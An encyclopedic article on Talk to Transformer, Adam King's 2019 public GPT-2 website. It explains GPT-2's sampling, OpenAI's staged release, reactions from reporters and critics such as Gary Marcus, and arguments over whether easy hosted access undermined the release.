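# Talk to Transformer, the public GPT-2 website of 2019

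## GPT-2's staged release and the website that ran it

Talk to Transformer was a free website where anyone could type a few words and have a computer program write what came next. The Canadian engineer Adam King launched it in May 2019. It ran on GPT-2, a language model that the San Francisco research laboratory OpenAI had announced that February but declined to publish in full for fear of misuse. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. King's site started with the second size and moved up to the larger ones as OpenAI released them. By November, technology reporters were sending their readers there to try the complete model.

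### How GPT-2 writes

GPT-2 is a language model. Given a stretch of text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary (a whole word or a fragment of one) is to come next. King's site generated all its text, from fake news stories to recipes, by repeating this calculation.

The probabilities come from training. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, with the single objective of predicting the next word from all the words before it. OpenAI chose pages from links posted on the forum site Reddit that had a score of at least 3 "karma", treating users' votes as a rough sign of quality. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. The file that holds them is called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights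 can run the model, or train it further on other text, without going through its maker.

Suppose a user types "The train was late because of the" as the prompt, the text for the model to continue. The table shows invented probabilities for the next word and how two common adjustments change them.

| Next word | Model's probability | After top-k sampling, k = 3 | The same, at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
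| snow | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| strike | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| driver | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| weather | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| all other words together | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The program samples each word at random, with the model's probabilities as the odds, because always taking the most likely word tends to produce dull, repetitive text. But sampling from the whole list can also produce bad text, because the thousands of words in the bottom row share a probability of 0.10 and most of them would ruin the sentence. If these words had the same combined probability at every step, the chance of writing fifty words without drawing one of them would be 0.9 to the fiftieth power, about half of one percent.

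In top-k sampling, the program keeps only the k most likely words and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. With k = 3, the example keeps "snow", "strike" and "driver", whose probabilities add up to 0.80. Dividing each probability by 0.80 gives the third column. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 gives "snow", a number from 0.50 to about 0.81 gives "strike", and a higher number gives "driver".

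If the draw is 0.63, the text becomes "The train was late because of the strike". The model then computes new probabilities from this longer text, perhaps with "by" and "at" near the top. The program draws again, adds the word, and repeats until the text reaches a set length. With k = 40, a value OpenAI used in its tests, there are 1,600 possible continuations after two words and more than 10 quadrillion after ten. This is why the same input returns a different response every time, as Boing Boing noted in a post on installing GPT-2.

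Temperature, a second control, sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so "snow" gains at the expense of the other two words in the last column. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes another method, top-p or nucleus sampling, as drawing from a set of likely words whose size varies, with the cut-off at a chosen total probability. At p = 0.5 the example would keep "snow" and "strike", since "snow" alone falls short of half. OpenAI made the samples in its announcement with plain top-k.

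Despite the website's name, users didn't really talk to GPT-2, which continues text and has no separate channel for instructions. They also needed some luck, since OpenAI reported that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that turned up often in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects.

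### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It withheld the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, along with the training data and training code, and published a much smaller model with a technical paper and sampling code. In the announcement, OpenAI named four misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. People could already do all of these by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that a model like this would make them cheap to do at scale.

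OpenAI called its decision to hold back the weights an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It acknowledged that some outside researchers had the skill to reproduce the model and publish it themselves, but argued that holding back the weights would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time to talk.

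In May OpenAI named the approach "staged release" and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models, with a chance to assess the effects after each stage. It published the second-smallest model at the same time. OpenAI judged that model riskier than the smallest one but substantially less risky than the full one, and thought many other groups could already train something comparable.

At first, the two largest sizes went only to partners. According to Solaiman and colleagues, a partner either received the model under a non-commercial legal agreement or got a secure interface for sampling from it. The partners were Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. The agreement barred partners from passing the model to anyone else and required them to show OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review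 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI also released a public dataset of text generated by all four models, with roughly 250,000 samples per model and setting. This let anyone read the full GPT-2's output six months before they could run the model themselves.

The third size followed in August, together with the six-month report. OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the third size changed its mind. It released the full model, with its code and weights, on 5 November 2019 and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It described the staged release as a test case for later developers.

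Coverage from 2019 can be confusing because the model sizes go by two sets of numbers. OpenAI first gave the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, then from August as 124, 355 and 774 million. In the notes to its public code repository, *gpt-2*, OpenAI explains that its original counts "were wrong due to an error". The models stayed the same, so the "345M" model on King's site in May is the 355M model of later documents. The figures count parameters, not the size of a file or of the training data, though Boing Boing wrote of a "345MB-trained model".

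| Parameters, corrected | Parameters in early sources | Published by OpenAI | On Talk to Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117 million | February 2019 | No record of it |
| 355 million | 345 million | May 2019 | From May 2019 |
| 774 million | 762 million | August 2019 | From August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion (1,558 million) | 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | From November 2019 |

### King's site

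The Verge's *Use this cutting-edge AI text generator to write stories, poems, news articles* describes King as a "Canadian engineer", while Digital Trends' *Get ready to waste your day with this creepily accurate text-generating A.I* describes King as a "machine learning engineer". Neither article mentions any connection between King and OpenAI beyond the use of its model.

The site's first dated appearances are from 9 May 2019. That day, King's entry went up on Product Hunt, where people present new products and others vote on them. It received 139 votes and finished sixth for the day, according to the page *Talk to Transformer* on the tracking site hunted.space. The blog Boing Boing posted about the site the same day in *This neural network completes your text* (2019), and The Verge followed a few days later.

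Talk to Transformer most likely opened with the 355M model, the second size of GPT-2 to be released, within six days of that model's publication. In a timeline published in August, OpenAI dated the site's launch to the same month as the model's release and described the site as a way to play with the newly released models. King's text on the site, as quoted by Digital Trends, announced "the new (May 3) medium-sized model". The word "new" could mean that an earlier version ran the smallest model, but none of the coverage from May mentions one.

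A visitor to the site typed or pasted some text, clicked a button marked "generate", and read the continuation. Product Hunt's *Talk to Transformer* page invited people to see how a modern neural network "completes your text" and described the site as "an easier way to play with" OpenAI's model. GPT-2 is a type of neural network called a transformer. The Verge's reporter found that it would pick up the form of nearly anything, including news articles, song lyrics, poems, recipes, and computer code. To get an answer to a question, the visitor had to make the prompt look like the start of a written interview, with "Q:" before the question, because the most likely continuation in that format is an answer.

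The most likely continuation of a prompt was often not what the visitor wanted. One reader on Boing Boing's forum, hoping for a limerick, began with a man from Toronto. GPT-2 continued in prose about a man who never made any money and who also founded the world's biggest hedge fund. Clicking the button again would have produced a different continuation, because each click started a new series of random draws.

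King explained on the site that OpenAI had so far released only small and medium versions of GPT-2, which were less coherent than the full model but "still produce interesting results". He also gave the parameter count and wrote that if OpenAI published the full model, "I'll likely get it running here." His plan to move to larger models as OpenAI released them was therefore public from the site's first month.

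King did as he had said he would. In August The Next Web reported that he had already put the new 774M model online. The evidence that he added the full model in November comes from reporters, not from King's own wording. Gizmodo Australia wrote in the week of the release that the full-sized GPT-2 was now available at TalkToTransformer.com. The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* recommended the same site as the best way to get a feel for the system, but didn't specify which size was running there. Gizmodo's statement is explicit and fits King's stated plan, and there is no good reason to doubt it.

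Anyone had been able to download the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model since February, and the weights of the model King was running had been public for days before the site drew any attention. Some coverage was misleading on this point, including The Verge's May article, which said the technology had been accessible "only to select scientists and journalists in the past". That was roughly true only of the larger versions.

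Most people had no practical way to use the released models. OpenAI's early instructions asked the user to copy the code repository with the programmers' tool git, install version 1.12 of TensorFlow (Google's software library for machine learning), install other Python packages, download the model data, and then run the program from a command line. A graphics processor was optional but made everything faster. This was a modest chore for a programmer, but someone who had never opened a command line would probably have given up at the first step.

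King's site ran GPT-2 on machines that King had arranged, so visitors needed only a browser. This is called hosted access. Visitors could generate text with the model, but unlike people who had downloaded the weights, they could not alter it or train it on other text.

### InferKit

In 2020 King moved from the free site to InferKit, a paid service built on the same idea. It had a web page for writers and a programming interface that let developers call the text generator from their own software. ToolsFine's directory page *InferKit AI-Powered Text Generation Tool* reproduces an FAQ in which King described the new service as a result of running Talk to Transformer, "one of the biggest AI demo sites on the web", and said that press attention had brought that site millions of users. The figure is King's own, and the page gives no independent count.

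InferKit sold text by the character. Best of AI's *Inferkit* lists a basic plan at $20 a month for 600,000 characters, or roughly 100,000 English words, and a premium plan at $60 for 2.5 million. Extra characters on the basic plan cost 28 cents per 10,000. The demonstration, once open, became a limited free sample of the paid product.

It is less clear which model InferKit ran. The AI writer Alan D. Thompson (2021) directed readers there to try Megatron-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that Facebook's AI researchers had introduced in April 2020. If that is right, King had replaced GPT-2 with a model about seven times the size of its largest version. King's answers, as reproduced by ToolsFine, mention only neural networks that "large tech companies" had designed and trained, with code under a permissive open-source licence. That description fits Megatron-11B but is not specific to it, so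 Thompson's identification is plausible but unconfirmed, and InferKit may not have used the same model throughout its life.

InferKit has since closed. AlternativeTo's *InferKit* says it was discontinued because advances in AI had made it outdated. It was apparently still working in October 2023, when All Things AI's *Inferkit* (2023) added a review in which the tester had it continue the story of Goldilocks. Toolradar's *Inferkit by the numbers* (2026) dates the closure to April 2024, but Toolradar is a software directory and cites no announcement from King, so the month is uncertain.

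## What users, reporters and critics concluded from the site

Talk to Transformer was posted on Product Hunt and Boing Boing on 9 May 2019, but much of the early press coverage stemmed from The Verge's article of 13 May. A day later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *If you're not wasting enough time on the internet* credited The Verge with finding the site and tried it on local questions. The Canadian technology site MobileSyrup repeated The Verge's observation that characters in GPT-2's stories appear and vanish at random. On 17 May someone posted the site to the community weblog MetaFilter, and within about two hours readers had filled the thread, *OpenAI GPT-2 Implementation* (2019), with new continuations of famous opening lines.

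Interest returned when OpenAI released larger models. In August, the BBC's *'Dangerous' AI offers to write fake news* and McCall's *The Creators Of This "Fake News Generator"* (2019) reported on tests of the 774M model without naming the site used. In November, Gizmodo's *Let's All Feed OpenAI's Predictive Text Generator the Dumbest Crap We Can* sent readers to King's site on a Friday night. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity called it the best way to see GPT-2 in action. The ConwayLife forum, which is about a mathematical simulation called the Game of Life, also had a Talk to Transformer thread.

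King later claimed that the site had millions of visitors, but no reliable count is available. According to Product Hunt's *Talk to Transformer alternatives*, the site eventually received 248 votes on Product Hunt, a rough sign of interest among people who follow new software. Its launch ranking is uncertain because Product Hunt's own page puts it fifth on 10 May, while hunted.space puts it sixth on 9 May.

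### Alarm

Tristan Greene of The Next Web, who had earlier mocked the press for its excitement over GPT-2, wrote the most frightened account. After trying the 774M model in August, Greene was "legitimately terrified" of what would happen if nobody found a way to detect machine-written text. Greene worried about "evil humans" using such tools to manipulate the population, not about a machine uprising, and thought this potential for manipulation made GPT-2 more dangerous than any gun.

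Greene admitted that most clicks on "generate" produced garbage, but found that it took surprisingly few more to get something convincing. The article ended by arguing that OpenAI had been right to delay the model in February, and that it was right to release the larger version when it did because the wider research community could not work out how to counter the model without having it.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was similarly shocked. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), she described giving the 774M model the false statement that vaccines have been shown to cause autism. It continued with a fluent passage about brain damage and infant deaths, and ended with links to two real scientific papers, neither of them about vaccines or autism. Mitchell wrote that she began to understand why OpenAI had hesitated. She also wrote that she had to run the prompt several times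 to get a passage this coherent, and even this one contradicted itself with the words "Vaccines may not cause autism".

Other people were more impressed than afraid. Nerdist's *This AI Text Generator Is Terrifyingly Human* described the output as "astoundingly coherent" and noted that OpenAI was still holding back a better version. One Product Hunt user fed the site sentences from social science papers and praised it for replying in a proper academic voice, with made-up examples to prove its points.

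### Play

On the forums, people mostly treated the site as a toy. A Boing Boing reader called it "A parlor game, but on steroids". Another reader's prompt about a banana produced a monologue about banana bread and banana milk, in which the speaker got increasingly hungry.

In the *OpenAI GPT-2 Implementation* thread, one user typed the opening of Franz Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, in which Gregor Samsa wakes up as an enormous insect. In GPT-2's continuation, an "insectous beast" from the bottom of the ocean became one of the best-known monsters in gaming history. Another user tried Spanish and got gibberish, which is unsurprising for a model trained mostly on English.

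Gizmodo highlighted a Twitter user's fake interview with the Moonman, who is furious at the suggestion that this is his first time on the Moon. GPT-2 continued it with questions about his dead wife and whether he was the Moonman the Nazis had captured in the Second World War. One enthusiast, Hsieh, made a book, *Transformer Poetry*, by giving GPT-2 the opening stanzas of 26 well-known poems and printing its continuations mostly unedited.

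Gizmodo's *Turns Out Elon Musk-Backed OpenAI's Text Generator Is More Funny Than Dangerous* qualified the verdict in its headline with "For Now". The article consists almost entirely of joke screenshots, but its reporter also got the full model to write an "eerily good" fake letter about net neutrality from the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator. That letter is much closer to the misuse OpenAI had warned about than the jokes are.

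### Doubt

Some reporters treated the mistakes as their main finding. In *Now You Can Experiment With OpenAI's “Dangerous” Fake News AI*, a May article for the technology site Futurism, Robitzki wrote that "almost every single result was clearly written by a computer". Given dialogue from *The Avengers*, the site produced a scene in which the heroes fumble with a door handle and Tony Stark asks Steve whether he is "Tony the Iron Man". Robitzki thought that AI capable of writing fake news might arrive soon but did not yet exist.

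When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked who would win the city's mayoral primary, GPT-2 named an unknown woman called Sandy Davenport before writing at length about Bill Peduto, then the mayor of Pittsburgh. In August the computer scientist Noel Sharkey told the BBC that he got "laughable results" from headlines. "Turkeys hate Christmas" produced a claim that Turkey is the only nation that doesn't celebrate Christmas. A prompt in which Boris Johnson loved the backstop, a disputed Brexit arrangement for the Irish border, produced gibberish, but the story became more coherent when Sharkey changed "loves" to "hates".

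The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the most developed argument from such mistakes in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He acknowledged that the model almost always wrote grammatical sentences, kept to a prompt's topic and characters, handled typing errors, and could often name an eclipse from a description. But he thought it had no understanding of what it wrote, and he tested this with prompts that a child could finish.

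Gary Marcus tested whether GPT-2 could keep count of objects described in a prompt. When a prompt put two trophies on a table, added another and left the total blank, GPT-2 answered "five trophies". When another put one cookie on each of four plates, GPT-2 gave the total as 24, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Facebook's chief AI scientist had dismissed the problem as a quirk of numbers when Marcus first raised it in October 2019, so Marcus added prompts about where objects were and the effects of accidents. GPT-2 did badly on those too.

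GPT-2 first gave sensible answers to Marcus's home-town prompts. It completed the Athens prompt with fluent Greek, and its languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai also fit. Marcus then tried five places that he expected to be rarer in the training data. Only Figueres, in Spain, got a fitting answer, Spanish. GPT-2 gave Creole for Mykonos, Spanish for Cleveland and Trenton, and English for Hamburg. Rarity can't fully explain these errors, since Hamburg is Germany's second-largest city.

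Marcus told readers they would quickly see the same unpredictable behaviour on King's site. He probably ran his own tests there, because he got similar results from a demonstration by the company Hugging Face and called it "another implementation". He also reported that GPT-2 had scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2019. He doesn't give the number of questions or a human score in the essay, so the percentage adds little to the examples.

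One weakness of the examples is that each answer was a random draw, so a single wrong answer doesn't show that GPT-2 gave the right one a low probability. Marcus ran one prompt about a man from Delphi three times. The prompt said that Delphi is in Greece, and GPT-2 gave the man's language as Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". Marcus would presumably reply that anyone who understood the question would say Greek every time.

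Marcus took GPT-2's failures as evidence against the view, associated with John Locke, that experience is enough to produce intelligence, since the model had learned from an enormous amount of text with almost nothing built in about grammar, objects or time. He also rejected a remark by OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever that perfect prediction of the next word would amount to understanding. Marcus argued that people understand plenty of sentences they could never have predicted, so prediction and understanding must be different things.

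But a model that writes "five" after the trophies prompt has also made a bad prediction, so the examples can't show that a much better predictor would still be unable to count trophies. Testing that required giving the same prompts to a better predictor.

### The same prompts on GPT-3

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander entered nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, word for word, into an advanced version of its successor, GPT-3, to which OpenAI had given him access. He described the test in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He also checked each prompt with a similar example in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own by hand, and found that it had not.

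| Prompt, shortened | GPT-2's answer | Advanced GPT-3's answer | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | Five | Three | Right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 | 4 | Right |
| I left my keys in a pub and went home; they are now | On an old genie in a tower in England | In my purse | Wrong |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | 6–8 drops of beer | A third of a litre of water | Wrong |
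| If you drink hydrochloric acid by the bottle | You get sick of it fast | You will probably die | Right |
| If you drop an anvil on your foot | It will tend to cramp up | It will tend to bleed | Doubtful |
| I grew up in Mykonos; I speak fluent | Creole | Greek | Right |
| I grew up in Trenton; I speak fluent | Spanish | Spanish | Doubtful |
| I grew up in Hamburg; I speak fluent | English | German | Right |

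Alexander counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strict the marking is, and defended some of the other answers. He argued that an American who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, would hardly boast in English of speaking fluent English, so Spanish is a reasonable way to continue the sentence. When he asked instead for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English. He also argued that "my keys are now" suggests that the keys have moved. When he used a plain question-and-answer format to ask about keys left on a table in a bar, GPT-3 answered correctly.

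The comparison is a little biased against GPT-2, because Alexander used only prompts that it had already failed. On a second run it would have got some of them right by luck. If its success rate on each prompt had been 20.6%, as on Marcus's benchmark, it would have got about two of the nine right on average, and five or more only about 2% of the time. So luck is a poor explanation for GPT-3's score, even on the strict count.

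Alexander argued that the failures Marcus cited tended to disappear in the next model, within a year or two, and so could not be evidence of a permanent barrier. He did not claim that GPT-3 had real intelligence, and said that Marcus might still be right about that. In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quoted, Marcus predicted that he and his co-author Ernest Davis would keep finding failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in the next model. The trophy and cookie examples describe GPT-2 and are no guide to what current models can do.

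### Why people disagreed

Part of the disagreement arose because King kept replacing the site's model with larger ones. Robitzki used a model less than half the size of the one that frightened Greene. But Greene and Sharkey tried the same size in the same month and formed opposite opinions, and Marcus was still scathing after the full model came out.

Luck and selection also help explain why people reached different conclusions about the site. OpenAI had estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about 50% of the time on familiar topics. If tries are independent, the chance of getting at least one good sample is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% in three tries and about 97% in five. A visitor who clicks three times and posts the best result will usually have something impressive to show, and people who see the screenshot don't see the other two. Someone who tries only once has an even chance of getting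 a poor sample, and may leave the site after seeing it.

This calculation somewhat overstates the chance of a good result, because some prompts are harder than others and retrying a hopeless one doesn't help. If half of all prompts succeed 80% of the time and the other half only 20%, the average is still 50%, but the chance of a good result in three tries falls to 74%.

OpenAI selected its samples too. In a footnote to its February announcement, it admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" but thought the samples were not too unrepresentative. The Gradient gives a stronger case, an interview with GPT-2 that *The Economist* ran in December 2019. For every answer the magazine printed, it left out four that were less coherent or less funny. If each answer has a 50% chance of being good, the chance of getting ten good answers is about 0.1% without selection and about 73% with five tries at each.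 A reader who didn't know about the discarded answers would have badly overestimated GPT-2's ability to hold a conversation.

People also wanted different things from the site. Gizmodo's readers often preferred wrong answers because they were funnier. Greene was thinking of propagandists, who can discard any number of bad samples and publish a good one. Marcus wanted to know whether anyone could rely on what GPT-2 wrote. Generating more samples helps much less with that, because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which sample to keep.

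## Whether the site weakened the staged release

King's site ran only versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published, so it can't have weakened the staged release by leaking a model. If it weakened the release at all, it did so by making published models much easier to use. One can argue that this mattered, that the site helped OpenAI's plan more than it hurt it, or that the plan had little effect to begin with. Nobody seems to have published a full argument for any of these views about King's site specifically, although OpenAI and its critics supplied most of the premises.

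### The case that it did

OpenAI's staged release mainly held back people with little or moderate skill. Not knowing how to run GPT-2 was part of what kept them from misusing it. King's site let them run it without that knowledge, which removed some of the protection.

Solaiman and colleagues nearly state each of these premises in OpenAI's 2019 report, but they never draw the conclusion. They sort possible malicious users into three tiers. The lowest tier is people with few skills and resources, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier is people with moderate programming skills who are willing to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The highest tier is "advanced persistent threats", skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. They conclude that staged release would "primarily affect the low and middle ends of the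 actor distribution".

That is plausible, but it mostly concerns the models OpenAI was still withholding. A moderately skilled spammer couldn't run the 1.5B model in June 2019 because OpenAI hadn't published the weights, and King's site didn't change that. The site gave access only to the published sizes, mainly to people who couldn't install them. The argument that it weakened the staged release therefore works only if OpenAI was also relying on the difficulty of installing GPT-2 as a second barrier.

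There is little sign that OpenAI relied on GPT-2 being difficult to run. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) mentions researchers who released code but deliberately made it hard for non-experts to use, whereas OpenAI published installation instructions. In May OpenAI listed "ease of use (by various users)" among the factors in its release decision, but this referred to how easily each model size produced coherent text, not to the interface. By August OpenAI knew about the site, and King had said publicly that he would probably host the full model. If a browser version made the larger models too risky to publish, OpenAI could have waited. The argument that the site weakened the staged release therefore fits the May release best, when OpenAI may not have expected a public website within days.

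The claim that lack of skill holds people back has better support. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish a "data hazard", such as a published model that someone with technical ability could use to cause harm, from a "product hazard", software that anyone can use directly. Products also tempt people with weak motives, including those who deceive others for fun. By these definitions, GPT-2's weights were at most a data hazard until somebody built a product on them. Their own example is very similar to King's site. Experts could generate fairly realistic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it instantly, which was immediately useful for fake accounts. By contrast, nobody had turned Face2Face, a three-year-old technique for changing a person's expressions in video, into an easy product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this made harmful use "vastly less likely".

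But a skill barrier is a poor filter. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes how Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, published their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute online had a working chatbot. Shevlane grants that people determined enough to do this might be more responsible on average, but considers it a very imprecise and insecure form of control. By the same reasoning, most of the people who gained access through King's site wouldn't have taken much trouble to get GPT-2, and few of them were likely to run a serious disinformation campaign.

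Solaiman and colleagues named Talk to Transformer in "Trend 4" of their forecast, which covers the usability of tools. They expected the site, along with Hugging Face's similar Write With Transformer, to "broaden the number of actors who can use language models". They wrote that less skilled attackers might benefit, which would narrow but not close the gap between them and more capable ones. Elsewhere in the report, they warned that easy interfaces can enable malicious use by otherwise unskilled people. They cited as precedents the DeepFakes app, which swaps faces in videos, and LOIC, a program for flooding a website with traffic.

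But this warning was about a public programming interface for producing text at scale, which Solaiman and colleagues feared someone would eventually build. A script could use such an interface to request thousands of texts unattended, whereas on King's site a person had to click for each one. Suppose a click and a quick read take 30 seconds and half the samples are usable. A person using the site would get 60 usable texts an hour, while someone who needs three minutes to write a short comment by hand would produce 20. On these invented figures, the site triples a troll's output, which is useful but far less than an automated system could produce. A visitor could have written a script to press the button, but anyone able to do that could probably have installed GPT-2 too. King later sold access through a programming interface, with InferKit, but by then the staged release was over.

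OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 are better evidence that easy access matters. According to Shevlane, OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and wanted to stop outside developers from using it to build open-ended text generators, though a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. Talk to Transformer was an open-ended text generator. GPT-3 was a stronger model and OpenAI had commercial reasons for controlling it, so the rule doesn't establish what OpenAI thought of King's site in 2019. But it suggests that OpenAI came to see this kind of site as a risk.

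### The website compared with the weights

How much the site added depends on what people could already do with a downloaded copy of GPT-2.

| | Skill needed | Volume possible | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to Transformer | Typing into a browser | One text per click, within any limits King set | King, at any time |
| Downloaded weights | Installing software and using a command line | As much as the user's hardware can produce | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
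| Fine-tuning the weights | The same, plus collecting text and running the training | The same, in a chosen style or on a chosen subject | Nobody, once the user has a copy |

Fine-tuning makes the output more predictable. OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, for example, so that it could write a review to match a given star rating and product category. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned it on extremist texts. Visitors to King's site couldn't fine-tune the model, but they could give it a long passage to imitate, which Solaiman and colleagues call "context forcing". This was a weak substitute, though someone who pasted in several angry reviews had a good chance of getting another.

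As a qualification to the last column, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a platform can stop distributing a model's weights, which makes it harder for new users to get them. This doesn't remove existing copies, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on its user's own computer. Licences also do little to control how a model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

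### The case that it helped

One reason to think that the site was good for the staged release is that its operator, King, could have limited requests, blocked abusive users, gone back to a smaller model or closed the site. In May 2019 the researchers behind GROVER, a model for generating and detecting fake news, showed how easy it is to intervene in this way. They had put a version the size of the full GPT-2 online for anyone to try. According to Fly (2019), in *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector*, they suddenly cut the public model to 345 million parameters, then restored the larger one. OpenAI could not have withdrawn weights that people had already downloaded.

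However, King, not OpenAI, had the power to intervene, and there is no record of him using it against misuse. This power was also less useful than usual because the weights were already public. Developers who want this kind of control normally host a model first and publish the weights later, if at all. Even then, the weights can leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that those of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release began. Closing King's site would have stopped only the people who couldn't run GPT-2 any other way, but their access was supposedly the problem. King could therefore have stopped much of any harm the site was doing, provided he noticed it.

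OpenAI's August timeline is also some evidence that the site did not weaken the staged release. It lists the launch of Talk to Transformer without complaint, next to Hugging Face's decision to withhold a large model, which would be odd if OpenAI thought the site had undermined its plan. Still, OpenAI had little to gain from objecting to a lawful use of a model it had published, and its report from the same year lists such tools as a possible help to attackers. The timeline shows that OpenAI tolerated the site and perhaps mildly approved of it.

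The best argument on this side is public education. In February OpenAI wrote that people would need to become more sceptical of text they find online. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that they hoped the nine-month delay had also given the public time to adapt and to read everything with a little more suspicion. People can hardly adapt to a technology they have never seen. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made a similar point the day after GPT-2's announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He wrote that such tools "remain abstract and mysterious" to people who can't use them, and that people need a real understanding of them to make informed decisions. He was discussing whether to publish the full weights, but the point applies even better to a website, since most people can't use weights.

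Mitchell's vaccine test on King's site helped her understand OpenAI's caution, but she was already an expert. Someone who saw only the Moonman interview and other jokes might have wrongly concluded that machine-written text is always easy to spot, at a time when the models were improving. Visitors also knew that a machine had written the text, unlike people deceived by a fake review.

### The case that there was little to weaken

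If GPT-2 was never very dangerous, the site can't have done much harm by spreading it. Many researchers thought the danger was overstated. Howard described a largely negative response from academics in natural language processing, who said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate hype. Mitchell described a more divided field, in which some people praised OpenAI's caution and others called it a public relations stunt because developers had already published the details of similar models.

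Howard agreed that GPT-2 involved no real algorithmic leap, but he thought academics who dismissed it were missing the point, because showing that something is possible is often the most important step. He was sure that people would use the model maliciously. His answer on whether OpenAI should publish it was "Frankly, I don't know." He thought publishing it would make the misuse start sooner, but withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

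GPT-2 could still do harm despite the lack of common sense that Mitchell stressed. In *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), the Stanford student Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision and argued that fake news had never needed to be consistent or convincing. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Fake public comments in favour of ending net neutrality had been recognisable because they followed almost the same format, and a language model could word each one differently at almost no cost. Astroturfing requires many texts, so the worry applies much more to the weights than to a site that produced one text per click.

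Another reason to doubt the danger is that writing the text may not be the hard part of spreading disinformation. *Beyond Release* notes that distribution limits the impact of AI-generated disinformation. A troll with 500 paragraphs from King's site would still have needed accounts to post them from and people to read them.

The other argument for this view is that OpenAI couldn't keep GPT-2 to itself for long. Howard estimated that rebuilding it would cost about $100,000. The full model had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting ten servers with eight processors each, at $7.34 an hour per server, would cost a little over $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. He expected a successful replication to take at least a couple of months and welcomed the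 delay, but he also thought that the most serious threats would come from organisations with $100,000 to spend. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to withhold the model, but conceded that the governments and large corporations with the most to gain could build their own.

This is a good reason not to expect too much from the staged release, but it doesn't answer the complaint about King's site. People with no technical skills were not going to spend $100,000 training a language model. Even if someone else had trained one and published the weights, they would have needed help to run it.

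GROVER is a better example because it reached the same unskilled people as King's site. For at least part of May 2019, anyone with a browser could use it to generate fake news with a model the size of the one OpenAI was withholding, while King's site offered a much smaller one. Fly called GROVER "a bit like getting a back door to the full-size GPT-2". Anyone who blames King's site for making text generation too easy has to explain what difference it made when GROVER and Write With Transformer were also available.

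### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Did anyone use GPT-2 to deceive people during the staged release, and if so, did they have the skill to run it without a website? Were the larger models much more persuasive than the smaller ones, or did the models OpenAI had released by May already carry most of the risk? How soon did other groups rebuild the full model, and did they publish it? Did visitors leave King's site more suspicious of what they read online, or just amused?

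## Evidence on misuse, model size and replication

### Misuse

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 mainly by reading public posts on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It treated talk there as an early sign of private work. It also consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence.

Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but nobody directly misusing it. They reported a small number of explicit public plans for misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of machine learning, and the researchers attributed their interest to press coverage after the February announcement.

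The discussion had declined by mid-May, about when Talk to Transformer became popular, but this is almost no evidence about the site. In its report, OpenAI measured the decline up to "our mid-May release" of the 355M model, which King dated to 3 May. So the decline came either before the site's first publicity on 9 May or within about a week after it.

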